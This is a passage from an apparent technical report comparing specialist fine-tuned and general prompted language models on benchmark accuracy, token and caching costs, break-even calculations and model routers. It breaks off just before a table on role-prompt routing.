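Recent tests with free-form answers mostly favour large general models. In medicine, *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models on new cases that could not have been in their training data, and graded their answers against checklists of what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 led with 39.2%, well ahead of every medical model. The medical model MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, about the same as the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%. On wound photographs that no model had seen before, *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed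 and MedGemma* (2026) reported scores of 72.5% for ChatGPT and 62.1% for Claude, both above the medical models. Neither version of MedGemma did better than the general model Gemma 3.

The pattern looks similar in law, though the reason is less certain. *LexRubric* (2026) ranked general frontier models above most legal models on open-ended Chinese legal tasks. It also notes that most of the legal models are older and smaller, and that the two Saul models were built mainly for legal systems outside China. The ranking is a fair guide to what a company could buy for Chinese legal work in mid-2026, but it provides little evidence of how much legal training itself helps.

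The financial specialists did worse still:

- *FinReasoning* (2026) tested 16 general and three financial models on skills needed for research reports. The three financial models came last.
- *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) asked models to find errors in financial documents. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model flags. DianJin-R1-7B, a financial model, reached 15.8%, while the much older general model GPT-4o scored between 38% and 52%, depending on the kind of error.
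- In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), two financial models scored close to 0% on questions about long financial statements. Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from about 10% to 78% across the different measures.

Training can still help with such work. The paper behind the last of these tests reports that fine-tuning a newer general model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 6,301 worked solutions generated by Gemini made it better at following the structure of tables and raised its scores on other Chinese financial tests by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The older specialists had learned mostly from ordinary financial text, which does not teach a model to trace a figure through a balance sheet.

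The clearest exception to the general models' lead is a medical model from the Korean company NAVER. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the team started from Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT, trained separate specialists for exam questions, diagnosis and consultations, and then trained a single model to combine their abilities. On HealthBench Hard, a rubric-graded test of health conversations, the score rose from 23.8 to 51.5, the highest of any model in the comparison, including proprietary ones. On HealthBench Professional, it rose from 42.0 to 59.2, which the team claims is first place only among open models.

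Scores on four multiple-choice medical tests stayed the same or improved slightly, so the training mainly changed how the model conducts a consultation. The team taught this with 50,000 answers from another general model, Kimi-K3, whose system prompt had told it to ask for missing information, state its assumptions and check the request for mistaken premises. A similar prompt may therefore give a general model some of the specialist's advantage. The checklist scores are also not adjusted for length, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a checklist.

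Consultation skills and exam knowledge can conflict in training. The same report cites ConRub-Med, in which reinforcement learning with rubrics raised another model's HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its score on a hard knowledge test from 22.4 to 17.6. NAVER trained its specialists separately to avoid this. A company that trains one model for medicine should test it on more than one kind of medical task.

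A general model that beats the specialists may still not be good enough. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested three frontier models on five difficult cases written by clinicians. The models met 80% to 90% of the least important criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. All three models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. Five cases are too few to rank the models, but they show that a fluent answer can leave out the most important points.

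### Narrow tasks with fixed outputs

Small trained models do much better at sorting texts or extracting particular facts. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) reviews work on finance and concludes that domain training brings large gains in classification, judging sentiment and recognising names, but does not close the gap to frontier models in complex reasoning. In one set of results from *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026), FinGPT, a language model fine-tuned on financial news, classified the sentiment of news correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 63.4% for an unadapted version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old.

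Newer general models still trail specialists on some tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested relation extraction, in which a model reads a passage and names the connection between two things in it, such as a person and the company they founded. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion weights reached an average F1 of 0.844, and one with half a billion reached 0.828. GPT-5.4 scored 0.693 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.662. The small models had two examples in their prompts and the frontier models had none, but a 3-billion-weight model trained and tested without examples still scored 0.821 and beat the frontier models on all seven datasets.

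*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) gives a better idea of what training adds. It tested how well models assign each document to a category and to one of 51 subcategories. The fine-tuned model beat frontier models by 15 to 20 percentage points. It beat its own well-prompted base model by 8.7 points in choosing the category and by 29.2 in keeping to the list of subcategories. GPT-5 sometimes made up plausible subcategories. A program that accepts only the 51 valid names would catch these, but the model could still choose the wrong valid name.

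For text classification, the trained model can be a BERT-type encoder, which reads a passage and outputs a label instead of writing text. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), these encoders matched and often beat prompted large models at a small fraction of the cost and delay.

However, a trained specialist doesn't always beat a prompted general model on a narrow task. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) compared six models on distinguishing posts in a Reddit anxiety forum from posts in forums on other conditions. A prompted frontier model came first with an F1 of 0.846. An encoder with 110 million weights was close behind at 0.831, and its extra pretraining on mental-health text accounted for only 0.7 points of that score.

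The word "anxiety" or a variant appears in 69.3% of the anxiety posts. When the researchers deleted such words, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion weights lost 25.4 points, the most of any model, and a prompted frontier model lost 8.6, the least. A high score from the fine-tuned model would mislead anyone looking for people who have not yet named their condition. The billing agent could fail in the same way if every training example about refunds contained the word "refund".

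### An 8-billion-weight model that chooses tools

An agent with thousands of tools cannot fit all their descriptions in its context, so something has to choose among them. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to do this. Each model splits a request into steps, such as booking a flight and finding a hotel. For each step, a keyword search returns up to 15 tools, and the model picks one based on their descriptions.

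Training used 21,361 requests and had two stages. The small model first learned from worked examples written by Meta's much larger Llama-4-Maverick. Reinforcement learning then rewarded plans whose steps led the search to the right tools, as well as the choice of the correct tool at each step. In the test, a request counted as solved only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools, so one extra tool meant failure.

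The next table compares Qwen3-8B, before and after training, with Llama-4-Maverick, which has 402 billion weights. For Maverick, the table shows the best result from any of the prompted workflows.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Maverick, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 (source of the training data) | 20.5% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
| ToolBench G2 (mostly other tools) | 11.2% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
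| Gorilla (one tool per request) | 8.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| CRAFT (one tool per request) | 53.4% | 69.0% | 47.9% |
| TaskBench (several tools, new domains) | 55.3% | 72.8% | 80.6% |

The trained model did better on tools that were not in its training data, which suggests that it learned a general skill of matching a step to a description. A router that picks expert agents from short descriptions needs a similar skill. Maverick did better on TaskBench, with a workflow that does not split the request in advance. Zhou and colleagues think that planning depends partly on domain knowledge, which the small model lacked on TaskBench.

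The small model's win over one fifty times its size needs some qualification. Maverick, the larger model, came out in April 2025 and was far from the frontier by the time of this test, which included no current frontier model. Its score on ToolBench G3 ranged from 8.6% to 30.6% across the four workflows. In the workflow designed for the small models it scored 10.1%, about half the score of the untrained Qwen3-8B, so its size was evidently no advantage there. The researchers had also filtered the list of correct tools with Maverick's help and used the result for both training and testing. The trained models could therefore learn which tools counted as necessary from thousands of cases, while Maverick had a few examples in its prompt.

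### Size, age, familiar questions and effort

These comparisons vary several things at once, because a frontier model is usually both larger and newer than the specialist. The three financial models at the bottom of the *FinReasoning* ranking all started from Qwen2.5, while GPT-5 and other more recent models were near the top.

Training can make a specialist much better than its base model, yet the specialist can still lose to a general model simply because the general model is newer. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that medical training improved MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B by about 17% and 20% over their base models, but Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size with no medical training, had the best average in the comparison.

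Familiar test questions can raise either model's score. A general model may have been trained on a public exam's questions, which outsiders cannot check for most commercial models. A specialist is often trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another, so it learns the labelling habits of the people who annotated both. On the security documents, the fine-tuned model's lead shrank from 15–20 points to 7.4 when the researchers switched to real documents from elsewhere. The smaller figure is a better forecast for a company whose own documents look like neither set.

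Unequal work on the prompts is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, but few of the tests fix it. The frontier models in the relation-extraction test were given no examples in their prompts, although their developers' guides recommend trying some. Medprompt's gains on GPT-4 and the wide range of Maverick's scores show how much the choice of prompt can matter. The same problem distorted comparisons between medical models and their base models until Jeong and colleagues tuned a separate prompt for each model.

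Nearly all of these tests also leave out a frontier model fine-tuned for the domain. Warner and colleagues expect that medical training would improve the best general models further. Few buyers could try this, because the weights are private and OpenAI, for one, has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers.

A buyer choosing between available products doesn't need to know why one wins, but the reason matters for judging how long the result will last. If a general model wins because it is newer, a specialist trained on a newer base may catch up. When NAVER's team applied its recipe to a second base model, Qwen3.8-27B, both HealthBench scores rose again. If a company has its own labelled invoices, the labels are the part worth keeping, because it can use them to train the next small model, provide examples for the next prompt, and test both on its own work.

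## What each approach costs

A fine-tuned model that answers no better than a prompted one may still be worth having if it is cheaper to run. Whether the savings cover the cost of training depends on the number of requests, because the company pays for training once but for a long prompt on every request.

### The calculation

Providers charge by the token, with one price for input, which is everything the model reads, and a higher one for output, which is everything it writes. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* gives the cost of a request as

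$$c = T_{in}P_{in} + T_{out}P_{out}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $P$ the price of each. The input includes the system prompt, the employee's request, and any worked examples or retrieved passages. Examples add up quickly. In one labelling job described in *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), going from one example to nine raised the bill from $3.70 to $8.30, or to $5.60 with shorter examples chosen by people. A routed design also has to pay for the router.

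Suppose fine-tuning costs $F$ dollars more up front than prompting and lowers the cost of a request from $c_p$ to $c_t$. It pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_p - c_t}$$

requests. The computing is usually a small part of $F$. The team behind *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) trained adapters for models with up to 32 billion weights, each in under 18 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is 75 cents. People's time costs far more. If an expert paid $50 an hour needs five minutes to write or check each of 1,000 example answers, the examples cost about $4,200.

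A company that already runs a prompted agent can save some of this work by logging its requests and answers as training data, but somebody still has to check the answers. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of logging. The company also needs a test set whichever approach it chooses, so its cost doesn't belong in $F$.

### A large prompted model against a small tuned one

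A hypothetical billing agent has a 4,000-token system prompt, a typical request of 500 tokens and an answer of 300. In August 2026, OpenAI's large model GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and its small model GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20 (Lee, 2026, *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*). The table assumes that a tuned small model costs as much per token as Luna and doesn't need the long prompt, and that the tuning project costs $5,000.

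| Set-up | Input | Output | Cost per request | Requests before tuning pays off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, long prompt | $0.0225 | $0.0090 | $0.0315 | 161,000 |
| Small model, long prompt | $0.0009 | $0.00036 | $0.00126 | 6.25 million |
| Small tuned model, no long prompt | $0.0001 | $0.00036 | $0.00046 | |

Moving from the large model to the small one with the same prompt saves 3.02 cents per request, which is 97% of the total saving. Dropping the prompt saves the other 3%.

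The company should therefore test the small model with the full prompt before paying for any training. If the model is accurate enough, tuning adds only the last 3% of the saving and takes more than 6 million requests to recover its cost. If the model is accurate enough only after tuning, the whole saving depends on the training, which recovers its cost after 161,000 requests.

A small model is sometimes nearly as good as a large one without any tuning. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that 16,425 classifications of political texts cost about $4 with GPT-5.4 nano and would have cost about $71 with GPT-5.5. The average F1 was 0.632 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.660 for GPT-5.5.

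The assumption that a tuned model costs no more per token than an ordinary one favours fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, lists a tuned GPT-4.1 mini at $0.80 and $3.20 per million tokens for existing fine-tuning customers. Without the long prompt, the example request would cost $0.00136 on that model. This is slightly more than untuned Luna costs with the long prompt, so there would be no saving per call to recover the $5,000.

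### Prompt caching

A model processes every token of its prompt before it answers, and without caching it repeats this work each time the same prompt is sent. Prompt caching stores the intermediate results for later requests to reuse. On its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for at least 30 minutes, and 0.1 or 0.05 times the normal price to reuse it. At the 0.1 rate, sending the same prompt ten times costs 2.15 times as much as sending it once without caching.

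This removes most of the cost that tuning was supposed to save. The next table repeats the example with OpenAI's standard prices of November 2026, which are $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for the small model GPT-6 Luna. The tuned model is again hypothetical and would cost $0.0002 per request at Luna's prices.

| Model with the long prompt | Cost, no caching | Cost, cached prompt | Requests before tuning pays off, no caching | Same, cached prompt |
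|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.0480 | $0.0176 | 105,000 | 287,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.0120 | $0.0044 | 424,000 | 1.2 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.00060 | $0.00024 | 12.5 million | 125 million |

These figures leave out the occasional cost of storing the prompt again. On Luna, a cached 4,000-token prompt costs four thousandths of a cent per request, so a company has almost no financial reason to train a model just to shorten its prompt. Tuning can still save money compared with using the largest models, but again mainly because it replaces them with a small one.

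The discount applies only if the new request starts with exactly the same text as the stored one, and a date or an employee's name near the top of the system prompt is enough to prevent a match. Tool definitions come before the developer's instructions, so three agents with different tools can't share a cached prompt, even if their instructions open with the same company rules. OpenAI suggests sending the same list of tools every time and restricting which ones the model may call. Switching agents in the middle of a conversation also changes the beginning of the request, so the new agent has to process the whole history at full price. For 10,000 tokens on GPT-6.2 Sol, that is 2 cents instead of a tenth of a cent.

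Rarely used agents benefit least from caching. If the legal agent gets one request an hour, its prompt may expire before each request, and the company would pay 1.25 times the normal price each time. OpenAI also sells storage for at least 12 hours at 2.5 times the normal price. With that option, sending the prompt to Sol once an hour for 12 requests would cost about three times the normal price of sending it once, compared with 12 times without caching and up to 15 times with the 30-minute option.

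Prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens can't be cached. OpenAI calculates that over ten requests, at the 0.1 rate, extending a prompt of 221 tokens or more to that minimum is cheaper than leaving it short. This is a reason to add useful instructions but not filler, since irrelevant text can make answers worse.

The company can also use batch processing if nobody is waiting for the answers, for example when it sorts last year's invoices. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% batch discount on both input and output.

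### What the router, reasoning and searches add

How much routing adds to the cost of a call depends on which model answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic recommends for routing, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If it takes 800 tokens of input and outputs a 10-token label, routing costs $0.000085 per request. That adds 2% to the cost of a cached call to GPT-6.2 Sol but 35% to a cached call to GPT-6 Luna.

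Typed decision models are cheaper still. They take a question and a list of options described in text, and return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) measured one called Jev at $0.0079 per thousand decisions, with a typical delay of 138 milliseconds.

Even a modest labelling cost is hard to recover when the model being replaced is this cheap. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) describes fine-tuning an open decision model, Laya, to replace Jev. Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples to do about as well as Jev, depending on the domain, and on one dataset no number they tried was enough. The paper puts Jev's price at $0.016 per thousand decisions. If each label costs 10 cents, a company would have to make between 1.6 million and 50 million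 decisions to recover the labelling cost, even if running Laya were free.

Output can cost much more than the example assumes, because providers also charge for a model's reasoning as output. In the political-text experiments of *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, a request to Grok-4-Fast cost about 2.3 times as much with reasoning switched on. If GPT-6.2 Sol wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each billing question, the cost of a cached call would rise from $0.0044 to $0.0144.

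Searches add to the cost. OpenAI charges $2.50 per thousand calls to its file-search tool, so one search for the medical-benefits agent costs more than half as much as the cached Sol call. The model also has to process the passages found. Fine-tuning wouldn't remove either cost, because the agent would still need the current terms of the health plan.

Bills can differ from these calculations. Lee sent the same 4,116 requests twice through one service, which billed $51.56 the first time and $49.59 the second. Costs calculated from price lists did not match the billed amounts.

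### Measured costs per completed task

A model with a lower price per request can cost more per success if it fails more often. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) therefore divided the cost of an attempt by the share of attempts that succeeded. The study tested 16 open models and GPT-5 on 30 tasks in six levels of difficulty, from following an instruction without tools to planning over many steps under fixed constraints. None of the models had extra training for the tasks.

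The best open model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, passed 60.0% of its attempts, and GPT-5 passed 59.6%.

| Model | Attempts passed | Cost per passed task | Time per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, on a Mac at $0.50 an hour | 60% | $0.0022 | 16 seconds |
| Gemma 4 26B, on a cloud chip at $2.50 an hour | 60% | $0.011 | not measured |
| GPT-5, at list price | 60% | $0.033 | 41 seconds |
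| Granite 4 3B, on a Mac | 40% | $0.00046 | 3 seconds |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning, on a cloud chip | 48% | $0.062 | not measured |

Gemma cost about a fifteenth as much as GPT-5 when run on the Mac and a third as much when run in the cloud. The cloud figure may be too high, because it matches the Mac's running time multiplied by the hourly price of the cloud chip, which would probably finish sooner. But both Gemma figures count only the time the machine was working, and a company also pays for idle time.

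GPT-5 and Gemma had equal averages, but on the hardest level GPT-5 passed 10% of attempts and Gemma passed none. Each level has only five tasks, and GPT-5 was well behind the frontier by late 2026, so the ratios will not apply directly to a newer model. Qwen probably had far fewer weights than a frontier model, yet its long reasoning made it almost twice as expensive as GPT-5 per passed task when run in the cloud.

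Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion weights takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and calculation as serving one with 7 billion, which is roughly the ratio of their sizes. The estimate comes from a position paper that argues for small models and collects other people's measurements, but OpenAI's price ratios fall in the same range. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 25 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna in August, and GPT-6.2 Sol cost 20 times as much as GPT-6 Luna in November.

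### Idle machines and shared adapters

A company that trains an open model may have to rent or buy the hardware to run it. A chip at $2.50 an hour costs $1,800 for a 30-day month, whether or not anyone uses it. The chip would have to handle about 409,000 requests a month to match the price of cached calls to GPT-6.2 Sol, and 7.5 million to match GPT-6 Luna.

Buying hardware takes a long time to pay off at low volume. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that a single consumer graphics card handling a million tokens a day would take about 24 years (8,772 days) to pay for itself compared with a cloud service. The payback time falls in proportion to use, so at 30 million tokens a day it would be under ten months.

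Serving one user at a time also wastes most of a chip's capacity. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) ran a model with 1.7 billion weights on an Nvidia B300. The chip generated 445 tokens a second for one user and 2,346 in total for sixteen. Serving sixteen users took about a third as much energy per token, but each user waited three times as long between tokens. The two researchers are developing a competing chip, but the advantage of serving many users together is well known.

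Adapters let several specialists share this capacity. In the LoRA formula, every request requires the product $W_0x$, and only the small term $BAx$ differs between adapters. A server can therefore keep one copy of the base model in memory and batch requests for the billing, legal and benefits adapters together, adding the matching $BAx$ to each. LoRAX, the server that Zhao and colleagues used for their public demonstration, works this way, loading each adapter when a request first needs it. It can also move unused adapters out of the chip's memory.

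The demonstration ran 25 adapters of Mistral-7B on a single Nvidia A100. In a test with 100 simultaneous users, switching between adapters added about 7 milliseconds to a request that otherwise took 192. To isolate the switching time, the test used requests with one token of input and at most one of output. With requests of realistic length, the average time per request rose from 0.9 seconds with one user to 3.0 seconds with fifty.

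If 25 specialists share the $1,800-a-month chip, each costs $72 a month and needs only about 16,000 requests a month to match the cached price of Sol. They can share the chip only if all their adapters belong to the same base model. With three agents, the company would still need about 136,000 requests a month for each.

### Price cuts, retirements and mistakes

Prices can change before a fine-tuning project pays for itself. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, gives the earlier input price as $1 per million tokens. At that price, removing the 4,000-token prompt from each Luna request would have paid for a $5,000 project after 1.25 million requests. The cut raised the break-even point to about 6.25 million requests.

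Changing models can also raise costs, even if the price per token stays the same. Anthropic says its models from Opus 4.7 onwards may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens.

When a provider retires a model, a company may have to pay for tuning again. OpenAI already marks both GPT-4.1 models on its fine-tuning list as deprecated. If the company had to repeat the $5,000 project every year, it would need about 99,000 requests a month for tuning to cost less than cached calls to GPT-6.2 Sol. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) found in a preliminary analysis that how often a model was retrained affected the cost per request less than the choice of model and the number of requests per hour did. That is plausible for a busy system, where the cost of each training run is spread over many requests.

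Prompts need upkeep as well. Whenever the company changes the model, it has to rerun its test set and may have to revise instructions that the new model follows differently. But routine changes take much less work with a prompt. If the threshold for a second approval on invoices changes, somebody edits one line, whereas a model fine-tuned on the old threshold needs new training examples and another round of tests.

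At these prices, mistakes can easily cost more than tokens. If correcting a wrong billing answer takes $2 of a clerk's time, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents per request, more than four times the price of a cached call to GPT-6.2 Sol. If tuning raised accuracy by one point, the $5,000 project would pay for itself after 250,000 requests, even if it saved no tokens. But if the small tuned model's error rate were just 0.21 percentage points higher than Sol's, the cost of the extra corrections would cancel out its savings.

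## How well routers choose, and what routing gains

A router adds little to the price of a request, so its value depends mainly on whether its choices improve the answers. Most of the evidence comes from routers that pick between models. Good routers score a few percentage points higher than the best single model, largely by identifying the type of task. Few studies cover routing between prompts, and the gains from matching role prompts to questions are tiny.

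### Twenty-one methods with nearly the same accuracy

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods, from simple lookups to trained neural networks, on five benchmarks. Each benchmark records how well every model in a pool answered every question. A router picks one model for each question and receives that model's score. All the methods used the same training and test questions.

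The five best methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and none of the differences tested was statistically significant. Yet the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle router. The methods were just as close to each other when the score also accounted for each model's cost.

Nearest-neighbour lookup, one of the simplest methods, finds the training questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. It was among the top three methods on every benchmark. In the table, a question is "hard" if at most 33 models answered it correctly in EmbedLLM, or at most three in the other benchmarks.

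| Benchmark | Models in the pool | Best method | Nearest-neighbour lookup | Hard questions | Share of the oracle gap due to hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 13% | 64% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.4% | 68.4% | 14% | 65% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.5% | 67.2% | 43% | 81% |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 16% | 68% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.9% | 86.8% | 9% | 53% |

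Lu and colleagues think the routers mainly learned which models are strong overall. On hard questions, the correct answers came from models across the pool, but the routers kept picking the ones that were strongest overall. Two good routers could choose different models for as many as 70% of the questions and still get almost equal scores, because each answered about as many of those questions correctly as the other.

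More training made little difference. The researchers raised the number of training questions from 23,027 to 302,371, used a larger text encoder and fine-tuned the whole router. Eight methods improved by 1.24 points on average but remained about 13 points below the oracle. With the same extra data and the larger encoder, nearest-neighbour lookup matched their average without any fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues suggest that a question may not contain enough information to predict which model will answer it correctly, so a router may need to see the start of a model's attempt.

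### Routers against the best single model

Routers that all score about the same can still be useful if they beat the best single option. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten routing methods and two pools of models. One pool had 20 small models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the other had 13 large ones, including GPT-5. The routers were trained on 70% of the questions in each dataset and scored on the rest.

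| Way of choosing | Small models, 15 datasets | Large models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle router | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best routers beat the best single model by 3.9 and 2.6 points. Several others did worse than the best single model, including RouterDC with the small models (61.3%) and FrugalGPT and HybridLLM with the large ones (59.7% and 57.6%). A commercial router from OpenRouter averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets it could be tested on, while GPT-5, which was in that router's pool, averaged 65.6% alone on the same nine.

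The comparison is a little unfair to FrugalGPT and HybridLLM. Both chose only between GPT-5 and a much cheaper model, and saved money by using the cheaper one. HybridLLM cost 85% less than GPT-5.

Avengers-Pro, the best router for the large models, groups similar questions into clusters, as UniRoute does. It uses 64 clusters and picks the model with the best record in those nearest to the new question. At its most accurate setting, Avengers-Pro cost 6% more than using GPT-5 for every question. At another setting, it matched GPT-5's accuracy and cost about 30% less.

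Most of Avengers-Pro's gain in accuracy came from one dataset, SWE-Bench, which asks for repairs to real software. In this test, GPT-5 solved 16.7% of the SWE-Bench problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.3%, and Avengers-Pro solved 35.2%. SWE-Bench is one of ten equally weighted datasets, so this improvement contributed 1.9 of the 2.6 points. A developer who knew that Claude did better on these problems could have got the same benefit with a rule that sends software repairs to Claude.

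The gap between a router's score and the oracle's is probably a poor guide to how much routers could improve. An oracle router counts as correct whenever any model in the pool is right, even by luck. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the oracle scored 97.0% with the small models, though the best of those models scored only 59.3%.

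Lu and colleagues checked whether random variation between runs could explain their gap. When they sampled each model ten times and used the majority result, the oracle's score on their benchmark fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. But repeated sampling doesn't detect when a model picks the right option every time for a bad reason.

### Why task type captures much of the gain

A fixed table can beat the best single option if different options are best at different kinds of task. Suppose that a share $w_t$ of requests belongs to task type $t$, and that option $m$ answers a share $a_{m,t}$ of them correctly. A table that always uses the best option for the type gains

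$$\sum_t w_t \max_m a_{m,t} - \max_m \sum_t w_t a_{m,t}$$

For example, one model might answer 90% of contract questions and 70% of invoice questions correctly, while another does the reverse. If both types are equally common, either model alone scores 80% and the table scores 90%. If one model is best at both types, the table scores no higher than that model alone.

A router can usually tell the type of a request from its wording, but it can rarely tell whether a particular model will make a mistake in the third step of a calculation. It would need to predict such mistakes to close the gap between the table and the oracle. This would explain why the best routers in LLMRouterBench came so close to a table with one model per dataset. Distinguishing between requests within a dataset can still help when the dataset mixes several kinds. On ArenaHard, a set of varied, open-ended requests, the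 router GraphRouter scored 86.3%, compared with 77.2% for the best single model.

Lee measured how much of the gap a fixed table could close. Fourteen models answered 294 questions, 14 for each combination of seven task types and three languages (Korean, English and Hindi). The task types included coding, arithmetic, extracting data from documents and choosing tools. Lee ran the test twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times.

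The best single model, Claude Opus 5, answered 245 questions correctly, and the oracle answered 274. Using the best model for each task type gave 266, which closes 21 of the 29 questions between them. Choosing separately for each language added only two more. The table that Lee adopted gives up a few correct answers to save money:

| Policy | Correct answers out of 294 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
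| Claude Opus 5 for everything | 245 | $7.69 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 | $6.72 |
| Table that Lee adopted | 262 | $3.33 |
| Cheaper table, with all coding sent to Grok 4.3 | 259 | $0.51 |

The cheaper table is probably better for most purposes, because a difference of three questions is well within the variation between runs. About 88% of the adopted table's cost came from sending Korean coding questions to one expensive model.

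Between the two runs, which used the same settings, 5.37% of the 4,116 results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The adopted table's lead over Claude Opus 5 was 17 questions, or 5.8% of the total, which is not much larger than this variation.

A more serious weakness is that Lee used the same questions to choose the models in the table and to score it. With 14 models and only 14 questions per combination, some model will often look best by luck. If all 14 models were equally good and made independent mistakes on 15% of the questions, each would get about 250 right in total, but a table of the luckiest model for each combination would appear to get about 289. Real models share many of their mistakes, so luck contributes less, but it could account for much of the 17-question lead. The routers in LLMRouterBench were tested on new questions, so their gain of three or four points is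 a better forecast.

The table and the routers in the larger benchmarks may rely partly on the style of a dataset, such as a standard way of laying out answer options. Each of Lee's task types came from a single source, and the benchmark routers were trained and tested on the same datasets. Requests from employees have fewer such clues.

### A trained router for tool calls

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained router that outperforms both the best single model and nearest-neighbour lookup. It chooses a model each time an agent may need to call a tool, for example to look up a share price or place an order. A tool call needs the right function and the right values, so a program can check it strictly. The researchers ran about 97,000 requests through eight models to see which got each call right, and trained the router on 80% of the requests.

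For each new request, the router works as follows:

1. It combines the latest message, the names of the available tools and as much of the earlier conversation as fits into 512 tokens.
2. A small encoder with 67 million weights estimates each model's chance of making the correct call.
3. A correction step adjusts these estimates so that they match the success rates seen in separate data.
4. The router picks the cheapest model whose estimate is above a threshold. If all the models seem likely to fail, it returns the request to the agent without calling any of them.

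| Way of choosing | Correct calls | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano for everything | 67.8% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.3-chat, the best single model | 75.6% | $6.62 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup with ten neighbours | 76.5% | $3.00 |
| Switchcraft | 78.3% | $2.75 |
| Oracle router | 85.7% | $0.40 |

The gain in accuracy is modest but looks real. The researchers trained 20 versions on different random splits of the data, and every version beat both GPT-5.3-chat and the lookup. The 59% saving is more impressive. The paper also reports an accuracy of 86.4%, but that figure counts the router as correct when it declines requests that no model could handle.

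Switchcraft's advantage over lookup disappeared on a benchmark that the researchers had kept out of training. Three versions of the router, built on different encoders, scored between 89.4% and 89.9%, compared with 89.4% for lookup and 88.5% for the best single model. Switchcraft remained much cheaper than the large models, at about a seventh of the cost of GPT-5.4, but it declined only 3% of impossible requests, down from 57% in the original test. A trained router therefore seems most useful to a company that can train it on its own past requests.

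Labelling the requests with all eight models cost about $2,300. At the measured saving over GPT-5.3-chat, the router would recover that after roughly 600,000 requests.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that choosing a model only for the first message of a conversation cost 19% less than choosing again at every message, but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. A company's router probably also needs to process each new message, since an employee may ask about an invoice and then about the health plan.

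### Matching role prompts to questions

The formula for the gain from a fixed table also applies when the options are prompts for a single model. Routing helps only if different prompts work best on different kinds of request, and by enough to matter. For role prompts, the differences are very small.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* tested this with 1,140 open-ended questions, all answered by GPT-4o mini. The researchers compared using no role with three ways of assigning one. The first gave the model a general expert role for the field. The second used embedding search to find the closest of 38 detailed role prompts. The third used embeddings to make a shortlist, from which a second language model, Gemini Flash, picked one. A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being told how each answer was produced. The table shows the scores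 for four of these qualities and the average of all six.

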